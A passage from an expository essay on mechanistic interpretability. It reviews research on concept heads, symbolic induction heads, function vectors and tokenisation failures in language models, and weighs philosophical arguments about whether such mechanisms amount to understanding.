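Feucht and colleagues also used erasure to list the words and phrases that a model treats as units. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. Only 45% of these were multi-token words or names, and the list omitted over 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. The model may have something like a vocabulary of whole words, but erasure is a poor way to recover it.

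### Two ways to copy a word

A vector that stays much the same for "cats", "ca" plus "ts" and a misspelling does not depend on particular tokens, but it still stands for one word. Abstraction, as used here, requires a state that different words share. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, the source of the waxwing example, provides evidence of such a state. In that paper, Feucht and colleagues searched Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b for attention heads that copy meanings rather than tokens.

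They gave every head two scores by patching its activations from a text that repeats a sequence of random tokens into one that doesn't. The token-copying score measures how much this raises the probability of the next token, and it identifies ordinary induction heads.

For the concept-copying score, they put a name of several tokens after the random sequence and measured the effect on the name's second token. If the name were "waxwing", in two pieces, they would copy the head's output from the position just before "wax" and see whether "wing" became more likely one step later:

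concept-copying score = P("wing" with the head's output copied in) − P("wing" without it)

The researchers averaged this score over 1,024 names. A head that copies only the next token would help with "wax" but not with "wing", so a high score suggests the head carries the whole name. A head could also get a high score by copying any two tokens in a row, but when the researchers tested this with random tokens, the largest effects were at least three times smaller.

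The effects of single heads are tiny. The highest-scoring concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next-best head. But the two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it receives as "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while its concept heads attend to "ane", where the vector for the whole word should be. A few heads do some of both.

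The ablations are stronger evidence, because they remove many heads at once. The researchers gave each model a list of ten words and the start of a second list. The second list either repeated the words or gave their English translations, synonyms or antonyms. The researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads of one kind. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
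|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Hardly changes |
| Copy English words | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Translate | Hardly changes | Gets much worse |
| Give synonyms or antonyms | Hardly changes | Gets much worse |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it has two ways of copying them. The paper compares this to reading, where people can sound out letters or recognise a whole word. It cites a patient who read "canary" as "parrot" after a brain injury, having apparently lost the ability to sound out letters but not to recognise whole words.

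Llama-2-7b made similar substitutions when the researchers removed its top 32 token heads and asked it to copy a sentence. It wrote "my comments on his lines" instead of "my comments to his lines", replaced "in many cases" with "many times", and moved a phrase about "opalescent light" to the end. Llama-3-8b, after the same treatment, rewrote a four-line Python loop as one equivalent line. The researchers selected these examples, and they chose to remove 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. Even so, a model that had only associations between tokens would be more likely to produce gaps or errors than a different sentence with nearly the same meaning.

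### The same meaning in another language

If concept heads carry meanings, their output should work in any language the model knows. Feucht and colleagues tested this with pairs of translation prompts. One prompt might ask Llama-2-7b to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the other to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They copied the outputs of the top concept heads from the first prompt into the second. The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child", although neither prompt contained that word. The effect was strongest when they copied the outputs of 80 heads, and results were similar for other language pairs and for Llama-3-8b.

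This meets the definition of abstraction better than assembling single words does, because the copied state came from a Spanish word in a prompt about Italian and determined the output in a language that uses different tokens. A separate set of heads carries the choice of language. When the researchers copied those heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

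Even if one describes the state as an association between the words for "child" in many languages, the words would be associated through a common internal state, which contradicts the discreteness claim.

The two routes are more separate in some models than in others. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating the token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. The authors say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other three models. The amount of training cannot be the whole explanation, because ablating the concept heads damaged the copying of random tokens in OLMo-2-7b, which was trained on 4 trillion. Still, in all four models, ablating the concept heads harmed tasks that depend on meaning much more than it harmed other tasks.

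### Inputs that are not tokens

The vectors that Kaplan and colleagues inserted into prompts do not match any entry in the embedding table, yet the model could use most of them as input. The researchers then added such vectors to Llama-2-7b's token list, with a short training run that adjusted only the new entries. This shortened the tokenized texts in three collections by 10.5% to 14.5%, and the model predicted the next token almost as accurately as before.

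Marro and colleagues, whose models answered questions about a blend of apples and bananas, also tested inputs less like ordinary text. They shortened the durations of whole sentences as well as those of repeated words. In one passage, Alice buys milk, an apple, a potato and a loaf of bread, each in its own sentence. As the durations of the four sentences decreased, Llama 3's answer to how many items Alice bought fell from 4 to 1. In another experiment, they asked Llama 2 for the sum of 24 and 13 and shortened the durations of the two digits of "13". The first digit of the answer changed from 3 to 2, as if the second number had only one digit.

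Four repetitions of "apple" are interchangeable, but milk and bread are not, so the shopping result needs a different explanation. If a model went through the list item by item, shortening every item should not make it leave one out. The method also moves the sentences closer together, because each token's position depends on the durations of the tokens before it. The models may therefore be estimating the number of items partly from the length of the text.

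The strength of the effect varied considerably. Marro and colleagues used 200 word-counting tasks and 200 sets of instructions whose steps the model had to count. The table shows the average number of different answers each model gave as the durations changed. If duration made no difference, every figure would be 1.

| Model | Counting words | Counting steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.57 | 3.70 |
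| Llama 2 13B | 3.60 | 3.42 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 1.95 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.37 | 3.21 |
| Phi 3 Medium | 3.43 | 3.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.85 | 2.52 |

The figures include answers that make no sense, such as 5 for a word that occurs four times. Without these, Gemma 1's figure for counting words is only 1.34.

Marro and colleagues conclude that models learn a continuous representation of language and treat language differently from people. Their experiments show that the models respond to such inputs in an orderly way, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary reading, where every token has a duration of 1 and no input is a mix of "apple" and "banana". Kaplan's vectors are better evidence there because the model produces them itself while reading normal text.

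### Discrete and continuous at once

The discreteness claim also assumes that a system must be either discrete or continuous. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that language models are both, and that this is one of the main reasons they work so well.

The argument starts from the fact that some distinctions in language are sharp and others are vague. English verbs have a past tense and prepositions don't, and "a student are" is wrong. But the difference between "fast" and "swift" is vague, and so is what counts as a game. Even agreement, one of the sharper parts of grammar, has unclear cases, since both "a group of students is" and "a group of students are" are acceptable. Theories built on fixed categories and rules have trouble with the vague cases, and critics of neural networks long said that the networks could not handle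 the sharp ones.

Boleda replies that the functions inside a neural network allow both. The sigmoid function, for example, turns any number x into one between 0 and 1:

sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Between x = −1 and x = 1, the result rises gradually from 0.27 to 0.73. At −10 and 10 it is almost exactly 0 and 1, so the function behaves like a switch. Training can use either range.

To show that it does, Boleda cites studies in which a small part of a network handles one aspect of grammar. In an older translation model, changing a single neuron turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from "las partes interesadas" into "los partidos interesados". The noun, article and adjective changed from feminine to masculine, and the phrase now referred to political parties. In Gemma 2B, the same circuit handles subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. Boleda also cites GPT-2 small's circuit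 for choosing between the names Mary and John.

Boleda calls a process near-symbolic if a small part of the network is causally involved in a single linguistic construct, and admits that this definition is fuzzy. The definition also partly measures the wrong thing, because a process can be confined to one small part of the network without being discrete. L1H5, for example, computes a graded similarity between words. The seven separate weekday states in Llama-3.1-8B are closer to what "discrete" normally means, though they are positions in a continuous space.

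A reviewer of the paper objected that nobody had shown these mechanisms to be symbolic components in a broader sense, such as by supporting general rules or logical inference. Boleda agrees that the evidence on this is preliminary. Most heads in GPT-2 small also seem to have several roles, and several parts can often do the same job. Boleda replies that the network could have spread everything out this way but did not do so for some parts of grammar. That is enough to reject a strict choice between discrete and continuous, though it leaves open how much of a model's work is near-symbolic.

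### What tokens cost

Tokenisation does cause failures, and the clearest come from unusual splits. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama-2-7b handles "advanced" well when they split it into "ad" and "vanced", but not when they split it into "advance" and "d". After the second split, its top predictions include "raft" and "iet", so it seems to read the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, when "shown" is split into "show" and "n", the model continues with "ights", as in "nights". For the fifth of splits that the model assembled best, its top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the worst fifth. A tokeniser would not normally produce these splits, so the figures don't measure how often the process fails in ordinary use.

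For a long time, even the largest models said that "strawberry" contains two Rs. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word differently depending on its capitalization and the character before it. The variants listed in the paper use 22 different tokens, and a model has to learn each token's spelling separately.

The tokens still contain the information needed to count the letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a text is the sum of its counts in the tokens. If the tokens are "str", "aw" and "berry", the number of Rs is

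1 + 0 + 2 = 3

There are finitely many tokens, so a model could store the count of every letter in each one and add up the counts, but training may not teach it to do this.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word, where the right answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the larger models were no better. Yet probes could recover information about the letters from the early and middle layers, even for words outside the probes' training data. Activation patching suggested that a few components in the last layers, mostly MLPs, lowered the score of the right answer.

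Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the right answer. But the Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to most questions, so their last layers may favour a common answer whatever the count. Either way, the failure cannot come only from a lack of information about letters.

Some counting failures are not caused by how words are split into tokens. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small Llama and Qwen models how many times a word was repeated in a list. Probes could read the right number almost perfectly in every layer, but a late MLP block replaced it with a fixed wrong answer. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that every model it tested counted random strings more accurately than items with about a quarter as many tokens. When lists had an even number of items, each made of several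 words, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave the number of items 65% to 78% of the time and the number of separate words at most 12.5% of the time. It was evidently counting items rather than their parts, though often incorrectly.

Giving a model the spelling directly helps, but less than one might expect. Rabe and colleagues added information about each token's letters to its embedding and trained models of up to about 900 million parameters from scratch. In the largest, accuracy on counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and it got "strawberry" right. Accuracy on naming the letter at a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Even with this information, the model could not spell a single word backwards. Like the version without it, it wrote the word forwards instead.

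According to Rabe and colleagues, many models could answer the standard question about "strawberry" by January 2026, but recent ones still failed on small variations of it. The low scores in Datta's study are for small models that had to answer immediately. Counting is much easier when a model first writes out the word letter by letter, because each letter becomes a separate token. A model that can run programs can count the letters with a line of code. Models still struggle mainly when they answer without such steps.

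### Reading bytes instead

Developers can avoid these problems by giving the model single bytes, which in English text are single characters. The model then receives "strawberry" as ten inputs, three of them "r", however the word is capitalised. Rabe and colleagues note that such models can match or exceed token-based ones trained on the same data, but need much more computation.

Reading bytes instead of tokens takes more compute because the input is longer. "Northeastern" is 4 tokens for Llama-2-7b but 12 bytes. If each position attends to itself and every earlier one, a head computes 10 scores for the tokens and 78 for the bytes. The MLP layers also process three times as many positions. Some newer designs reduce the compute by learning to group the bytes inside the model, but Rabe and colleagues consider them riskier for large training runs because they are more complex.

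Bytes make spelling visible, but they are just as discrete as tokens. There are far fewer distinct bytes than distinct tokens, and hardly any byte means anything by itself. A byte-level model has to assemble almost every word it reads, yet it can predict text as well as a model that receives many words whole. It could not do this if discrete input confined a model to its individual pieces, because it would then know only about letters.

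## Abstract rules over arbitrary tokens

The Spanish and Chinese words for "child" occur in similar contexts, so a sceptic could say that training linked the two words and that their shared internal state is only a by-product of the link. A test that excludes this explanation needs words with no learned connection at all. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built one from random tokens. One of their prompts is

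iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe

The right continuation is "ks", because the third item in each complete example repeats the first. This rule is ABA. Under the other rule, ABB, the third item repeats the second, and the answer would be "ixe". (In the actual prompts, a caret separates the items and a line break separates the examples.)

The model can't rely on anything it has learned about "ks" or "ixe", because the researchers drew the tokens at random and never used the same token in two examples of one prompt. Counting doesn't help, since each occurs once. An ordinary induction head would need an earlier "ixe" to copy from, and there isn't one. A model that repeated one of the last two items, choosing between them at random, would be right half the time. Llama 3.1 70B was right 95% of the time. Psychologists tested seven-month-old infants on similar patterns in a 1999 study, which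 Yang and colleagues cite as an argument that people process symbols.

### One prompt in three stages

Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of attention head complete the pattern, each building on the output of the one before.

In early layers, symbol abstraction heads act at the last item of each complete example. At the second "iac", the head's query matches the key at the first "iac" because the tokens are the same. The head then copies mostly the earlier token's position in the example and little about its identity. The vector at the second "iac" now contains something like "same as the first item", which the researchers call the variable A. The vector at the second "ptest" contains nearly the same information, although "iac" and "ptest" have nothing in common.

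In middle layers, symbolic induction heads act at the end of the prompt, after "ixe". They attend to the second "iac" and the second "ptest", which completed the earlier examples, and copy A from both. The model now predicts that A comes next, without specifying a token.

In later layers, retrieval heads convert that prediction into a token. Their query represents A and matches the key at "ks", the item with that role in the unfinished example. Their values carry the token itself, so the heads copy "ks" and raise its logit. This requires the model to have already marked "ks" as A. Yang and colleagues assume it does so by adding a vector for the role to the token's own vector.

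"Symbol" may overstate how abstract this variable is. In these patterns, "A" and "the first item of the example" mean the same thing, so the heads may just be passing on a position, much as GPT-2 small passes on where the repeated name first appeared.

### Separating a role from its token

To test this account, the researchers needed to distinguish a state that carries a role from one that carries a token. They used activation patching with two kinds of source text:

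| Use | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the copied state | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe | ks |
| Source for the role test | ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks | ks |
| Source for the token test | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ixe ks | ixe |

In the role test, the source text follows ABB, but its examples end in the same tokens as the receiving text's, and the right answer in both texts is "ks". Copying a state that carries only a token should therefore change nothing. Copying a state that carries the role B should push the model towards "ixe", which is the second item of the receiving text's unfinished example and is wrong in both texts. In the token test, both texts follow ABA, so only a state that carries the token itself should favour "ixe".

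The researchers scored each patch by how far it moved the model towards "ixe":

score = (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") with the patch − the same difference without it

The role test had an effect at the last item of each example in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. The token test had its effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. The three-stage account predicts these places and this order, and the heads' attention weights fit it too. But the patching used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, and the score measures how far the logits moved, not how often the answer changed.

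Ablation showed that the model needs these heads. As the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had the same effect only once almost every head was gone.

The role states are not perfectly abstract, because they also contain some information about the token. The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads were similar mainly when the role was the same, but they were also somewhat more similar when the token was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is identical.

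Yang and colleagues also tested two kinds of analogy and 13 models from four families, and found similar stages, though different tasks may use different heads. They report one exception, GPT-2, whose versions did badly on the task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads.

### When models learn roles and when they learn associations

GPT-2's design does not prevent it from learning such rules. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained new models with the layout of GPT-2 small only on ABA and ABB patterns, and the models learned them. (Webb also co-wrote the earlier paper.) Each prompt had one complete example and one unfinished one, five tokens in all.

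These models developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. At the end of the prompt, their early layers represented which of the last two tokens was A and which was B, and their later layers represented which one was the right answer.

To measure whether a model used a general representation of roles, Li and Webb averaged its vectors at the third token over 1,000 prompts for each rule. They then changed the vector at that position in a new ABA prompt, at every layer:

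new vector = old vector − average for ABA + average for ABB

If the model represents the role separately from the token, it should now answer as if the example had been ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts where the answer switches this way. Li and Webb measured it at the point in training when a model first reached 95% accuracy.

| What they varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
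|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that always keep one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Number of training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |

The models trained on 200 prompts failed on new ones. In the other rows, even the models with low flip rates solved ordinary test prompts, so they must have used another method.

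When each token always plays the same role, a model can finish the pattern without comparing the tokens in the complete example. It can learn to check only that example's third token, then repeat the first token of the unfinished example if the third token always plays A, or the second if it always plays B. To expose this shortcut, Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained only on fixed roles were nearly perfect on ordinary prompts but failed on the reversed ones. This is the kind of association between tokens and categories that sceptics have in mind, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not reveal it.

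With much larger vocabularies, the models handled reversed roles even when every token had kept one role in training. Memorising the roles of thousands of tokens is probably harder than learning to compare two of them. A small vocabulary encourages memorising even when roles vary, perhaps because the same pairs recur so often. Fifty tokens form only 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, so in two million training prompts, each pair appears about 400 times under each rule. With 10,000 tokens, most of the roughly 100 million pairs never appear.

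Association can also be a temporary stage in training. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the model had mastered the task. A much smaller model, with two layers, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it could solve the task with 50 tokens, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to memorise. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template.

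Li and Webb then removed attention altogether. They trained a plain MLP that receives the embeddings of all the tokens joined into one long vector. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, and fell as the transformer's did when more tokens kept one role. The MLP needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, and the transformer about 20,000.

The same transformer design learned either associations or role representations, depending on its training data, and so did a network with no attention. We therefore can't infer that a model lacks abstraction because it uses attention. The result also counts against crediting attention with the abstraction, although attention seems to make it faster to learn.

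The pattern was similar in a second task, where a model reads a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and should answer "tall". But these models were all small networks, each trained on a single task. Li and Webb leave open how the MLP represents roles and how the process unfolds in a large model trained on mixed text.

### Vectors that carry a task

Yang and colleagues also checked whether their symbolic induction heads matched types of head that were already known. Across all the heads in Llama 3.1 70B, the symbolic induction score correlated at only 0.13 with the usual score for ordinary induction heads. It correlated at 0.82 with a score for heads that produce function vectors, so symbolic induction heads and function vector heads seem to be largely the same.

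A function vector represents a task that a model has worked out from examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts made of word pairs, such as words and their opposites. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed any task, and copied in one head's average output at a time:

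effect of a head = P(right answer with its average output) − P(right answer without it)

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" studies GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It takes the ten attention heads with the largest effects across many tasks and adds up their average outputs for a particular task to get that task's function vector. Unlike the concept heads in Llama-2-7b, which carry the meaning of a word to be copied, these heads carry information about what to do with a word.

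Todd and colleagues added these vectors to prompts that contained a single word and no examples. They tested only words that the models got right when given ten examples. On six tasks, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", it produced the opposite of the test word 67.7% of the time, up from 0.3% without the vector. It did so 52.7% of the time even when the sentence asked for a synonym.

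These results meet the definition of abstraction used here, because the vector comes from many word pairs that share only a relation, and it makes the model apply that relation to a new word.

### The same relation in another format

A function vector still depends on how the examples are laid out. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, and cause and effect. They presented each relation as English word pairs, as French or Spanish word pairs, and as multiple-choice questions. In all four Llama and Qwen models they tested, the function vector extracted from word pairs was nearly perpendicular to the one extracted from multiple-choice questions for the same relation.

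They therefore looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format, and summed those heads' outputs to make what they call concept vectors. In each of the four models, the top five heads for concept vectors were all different from the top five for function vectors.

In one test, researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed English antonyms with translations into French, ending with "salty". Before they added an antonym vector, the model favoured the French translation and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points, when they added the vector.

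| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the starts of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". So the function vector from French prompts encodes something like "give the opposite in a foreign language", and the one from multiple-choice prompts encodes a tendency to answer with a bracketed letter. The concept vector encodes "opposite" with much less information about the language or answer format.

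But concept vectors, the models' most abstract states, have less effect on their answers than function vectors do. They can strengthen a relation that is already in the prompt, but they rarely introduce one. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), tested this by adding antonym vectors to prompts with no examples. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 58% of the time with function vectors and 2% of the time with concept vectors.

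This limits what we can conclude about the symbolic induction heads, because they are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Yang and colleagues varied the tokens in their patterns but not the layout, so the role states they found may be nearly independent of the tokens and still depend on the format of the prompt.

The 2025 paper also found a limit in analogies based on order. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj", because the last letter moves forward by one. Opiełka and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 models for heads that represent "next" or "previous" consistently across known lists and arbitrary sequences. On their measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect, no head scored above 0.16, while the best head for relations such as antonyms scored 0.75.

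The 70B model could still name the next or previous item in familiar lists 98% of the time. Given one example, it solved 35% of letter analogies with the normal alphabet. Its accuracy fell to 10% when the prompt supplied a slightly shuffled alphabet, and to zero with a heavily shuffled one. A model with a general procedure for "next" should have done better, since the prompt showed the new order. However, the researchers used only 20 prompts per alphabet, and a failure could also come from difficulty finding letters in the new alphabet.

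They acknowledge that their measure could miss a representation of order that is nonlinear or takes up a small part of the vector, because it compares the whole outputs of heads. Gould and colleagues found last-digit features shared by numerals, ordinals and months in another model, and Llama-3.1-8B adds months as if they were numbers. So models share some information about order between lists, but these experiments show no evidence of a single concept of "next" that works for any list.

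### Moving a computation to another prompt

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to claims about what particular heads do. Quirke studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In several cases, heads passed three common tests. Ablating the heads harmed performance on the task, a probe could identify the kind of question from their outputs, and restoring their original outputs repaired the harm. Yet copying those outputs into another prompt did not make the model perform the original prompt's computation.

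Time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest example. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, cutting the probability to about 15% of its original value. The most important head was L0H0. Restoring its output over the question, but not over the answer, repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. It therefore looked like a head that specifies which operation to perform.

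Suppose one prompt asks what time it is three hours after 2:00, and another asks about three hours before 2:00. If L0H0 carries "add", copying its output from the first prompt into the second should push the model's answer from 11:00 towards 5:00. In Quirke's experiment, such copies made the first prompt's answer about 3.4 times as probable (a log-probability increase of 1.209). On its own, this looks like a successful transfer of addition.

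Quirke then ran a control in which both prompts asked for the same operation but differed in other ways. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338, making that answer about 3.8 times as likely. Since the operation did not change in the control, the smaller rise in the main test cannot be evidence that the head transferred an operation. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including some in the wrong format. L0H0 seems to carry general information about its prompt, which makes many answers related to that prompt more likely.

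None of the heads or groups of heads that Quirke tested transferred a computation cleanly. The copied output sometimes had almost no effect, sometimes moved the answer the wrong way, and sometimes had no more effect than a control. However, Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

The method can detect a transferable state in at least some conditions. When Quirke added a known function vector to prompts that left the task open, success on comparison questions rose from 26.7% to 80%. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, which is the harder condition in which the heads were tested. An explicit request doesn't always block a vector, since the antonym vector in GPT-J overrode a request for a synonym about half the time. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that the models have no transferable state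 for these operations.

The result is most damaging to earlier studies that rely on ablation or probing alone. For example, Lan and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small needs some of the same heads to continue numerals and months, but this doesn't show that those heads perform the same operation in both cases. The result is less of a problem for studies that copied states between different texts and got a specific, predicted answer. In the names task, copying a state from a sentence about Bob and Alice reversed the choice between Mary and John. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying a state from a question about months produced the number 14 in an unrelated sum.

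The role test with random tokens also has a safeguard much like Quirke's controls. Both texts have the right answer "ks", so copying the answer, or general information that favours it, would not push the model towards "ixe". The two studies differ in other ways that could explain their different results:

- Quirke's prompts state the operation in words, so after the copy, other heads can still read "before" in the text. The random-token prompts show the rule only through examples.
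- Quirke chose heads by how much damage their removal caused, while Yang and colleagues chose heads by the effect of copying their outputs, which favours heads that can transfer something.
- Quirke required the model's preferred answer to change. Yang and colleagues counted any shift in the logits, so it is unclear whether their individual heads would pass Quirke's test.

Quirke's main test also covered only attention heads. Llama's addition of months depends on MLP neurons and on directions in the residual stream, where a transferable operation could exist even if no head performs it.

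Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, found some evidence for this in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B, one of Quirke's three models. Shan used three lists of 16 items: numbers, letters and four-digit binary codes. In one case, the model had to name the letter after "i", and Shan added the difference between two states from the number task:

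state for "after i" + (state for "before 3" − state for "after 3")

If the difference carries the change from "after" to "before", adding it should shift the model's answer from "j" towards "h". Neither letter corresponds to a number next to 3, so the number task's answers cannot explain such a shift. Averaged over both directions between numbers and letters, adding the difference moved the model 55% of the way to the new answer, measured by log-probabilities. Random vectors of the same length moved it about 3%.

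This success is narrow because Shan specified 36 combinations of lists, operations and wordings in advance, and only this one passed both rounds of testing. Most of the others never reached the transfer test because the model did not answer the original questions reliably enough. A vector for the wrong operation also moved the model 29% of the way, so only about half of the effect was specific to the operation. That specific part was more than twice as large for transfer from numbers to letters as for transfer from letters to numbers, which would be surprising if the model used one fully general operation for both.

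## What the mechanism implies about understanding

Whether a vector carries "before" from numbers to letters is a question about what a model computes. Many people go straight from facts of this kind to a verdict on whether the model understands. Written out, the sceptic's argument is:

1. A language model works by attention over tokens.
2. A system that works this way only associates the tokens it receives.
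3. A system that only associates tokens does not understand.
4. So a language model does not understand.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 is fair, apart from leaving out the MLP layers. Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "only associates" means.

If premise 2 means that the model has no internal states beyond links between particular tokens, it is false, because models represent a role such as "same as the first item" in nearly the same way for random tokens that have nothing in common. If it means that every step is arithmetic on vectors that began as tokens, it is true of any transformer. But premise 3, the claim about understanding, then implies that no system whose steps are arithmetic understands anything, whatever those steps add up to. This assumes most of the conclusion, and nothing about attention supports it.

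### The re-description fallacy

This mistake is an instance of the re-description fallacy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, by Millière and Buckner, defines the fallacy as arguing that a system cannot model some mental capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract terms. The same reasoning would show that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings, and that a brain cannot think because it is a mass of neurons firing. In *What Do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) adds that the argument undermines itself, since it would also show that a computer does not really do linear algebra because at a lower level it has only logic gates.

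Facts about mechanism can still count against understanding. Millière and Buckner accept such an argument if there is evidence that the type of system described inherently cannot have the capacity in question. Elhage and colleagues' smallest models show what this evidence could look like. Their one-layer model is in effect a table of token triples, and one can derive from this that it will make mistakes such as "keep in bay". Nobody has derived a similar limit on understanding for a transformer with dozens of layers.

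In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave another reason to care about mechanism. He imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stored a good reply to everything anyone might say to it. It would converse as well as an adult, but philosophers mostly agree that it would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the hypothesis that language models are Blockheads and looking for evidence against it. The worry is reasonable because models do memorise some of their training data, but stored replies cannot explain how Llama 3.1 70B completes patterns of randomly chosen tokens.

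In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly explains the mistake using David Marr's work. Marr argued that an information-processing system must be described at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the machinery that runs the algorithm. For a language model, next-token prediction is the problem and attention is part of the machinery. Claims about association and abstraction are about the algorithm, which neither of these identifies. Li and Webb's experiments support this view, because models with the same design learned different algorithms from different data.

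Klein agrees that this is a fallacy but offers a better argument, based on the formats that the architecture supports. Klein defines a format by the operations it allows and by what those operations leave unchanged. A set has no order, a list has exactly one, and a graph has structure that no single order captures. Klein holds that people need graphs, the richest of these formats, for language. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun because "to the cabinet" is a phrase inside a larger phrase. Klein argues that the residual stream supports nothing richer than a list. If so, language models reproduce patterns in a body of text without the capacities that people used to write it.

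This argument avoids the fallacy, but its scope is limited. Klein restricts it to very simple models, takes examples from the first GPT and calls the paper a draft that is not entirely satisfactory. Klein also accepts that programs can build complex formats out of simple ones, as when a programmer makes a graph from lookup tables. Only experiments can show whether training has built such a format inside a particular model. Even if Klein is right, it follows only that models handle language differently from people, and they could still understand some of it.

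### Reading understanding off a circuit

The opposite error is to conclude that a model understands something because researchers have found a circuit they can follow. Engineers can explain every circuit in a pocket calculator, but hardly anyone thinks the calculator understands numbers. GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between Mary and John is one of the best explained in any language model, yet nothing in it represents giving. Kelly similarly argues that a model may have an internal representation of spatial relations without understanding space.

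The labels that researchers give to features make this error easy. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means an internal state of the model and sometimes the thing in the world that the state supposedly represents. Philosophers call the internal state the "vehicle" and what it represents the "content". An experiment can find a vehicle without showing what its content is. A direction that responds to texts about cats might represent cats, cat-shaped things, or just the words that tend to occur near "cat". Someone who doubts that language models understand could accept the last possibility without changing their view.

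Williams and colleagues also question whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. A biologist can study an animal as a system of organs, cells or molecules, and the best choice depends on the purpose. Researchers have likewise found several sets of connections in GPT-2 small that can do the names task. A conclusion about understanding based on one of these descriptions might not hold under another.

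Williams and colleagues recommend combining work on mechanisms with careful study of behaviour, especially of unusual cases where a model breaks down. In the names circuit, for example, adding a second mention of Mary revealed how little the model's procedure depends on who gave what to whom. The diagram of heads alone could not have established this.

### Reference to the world

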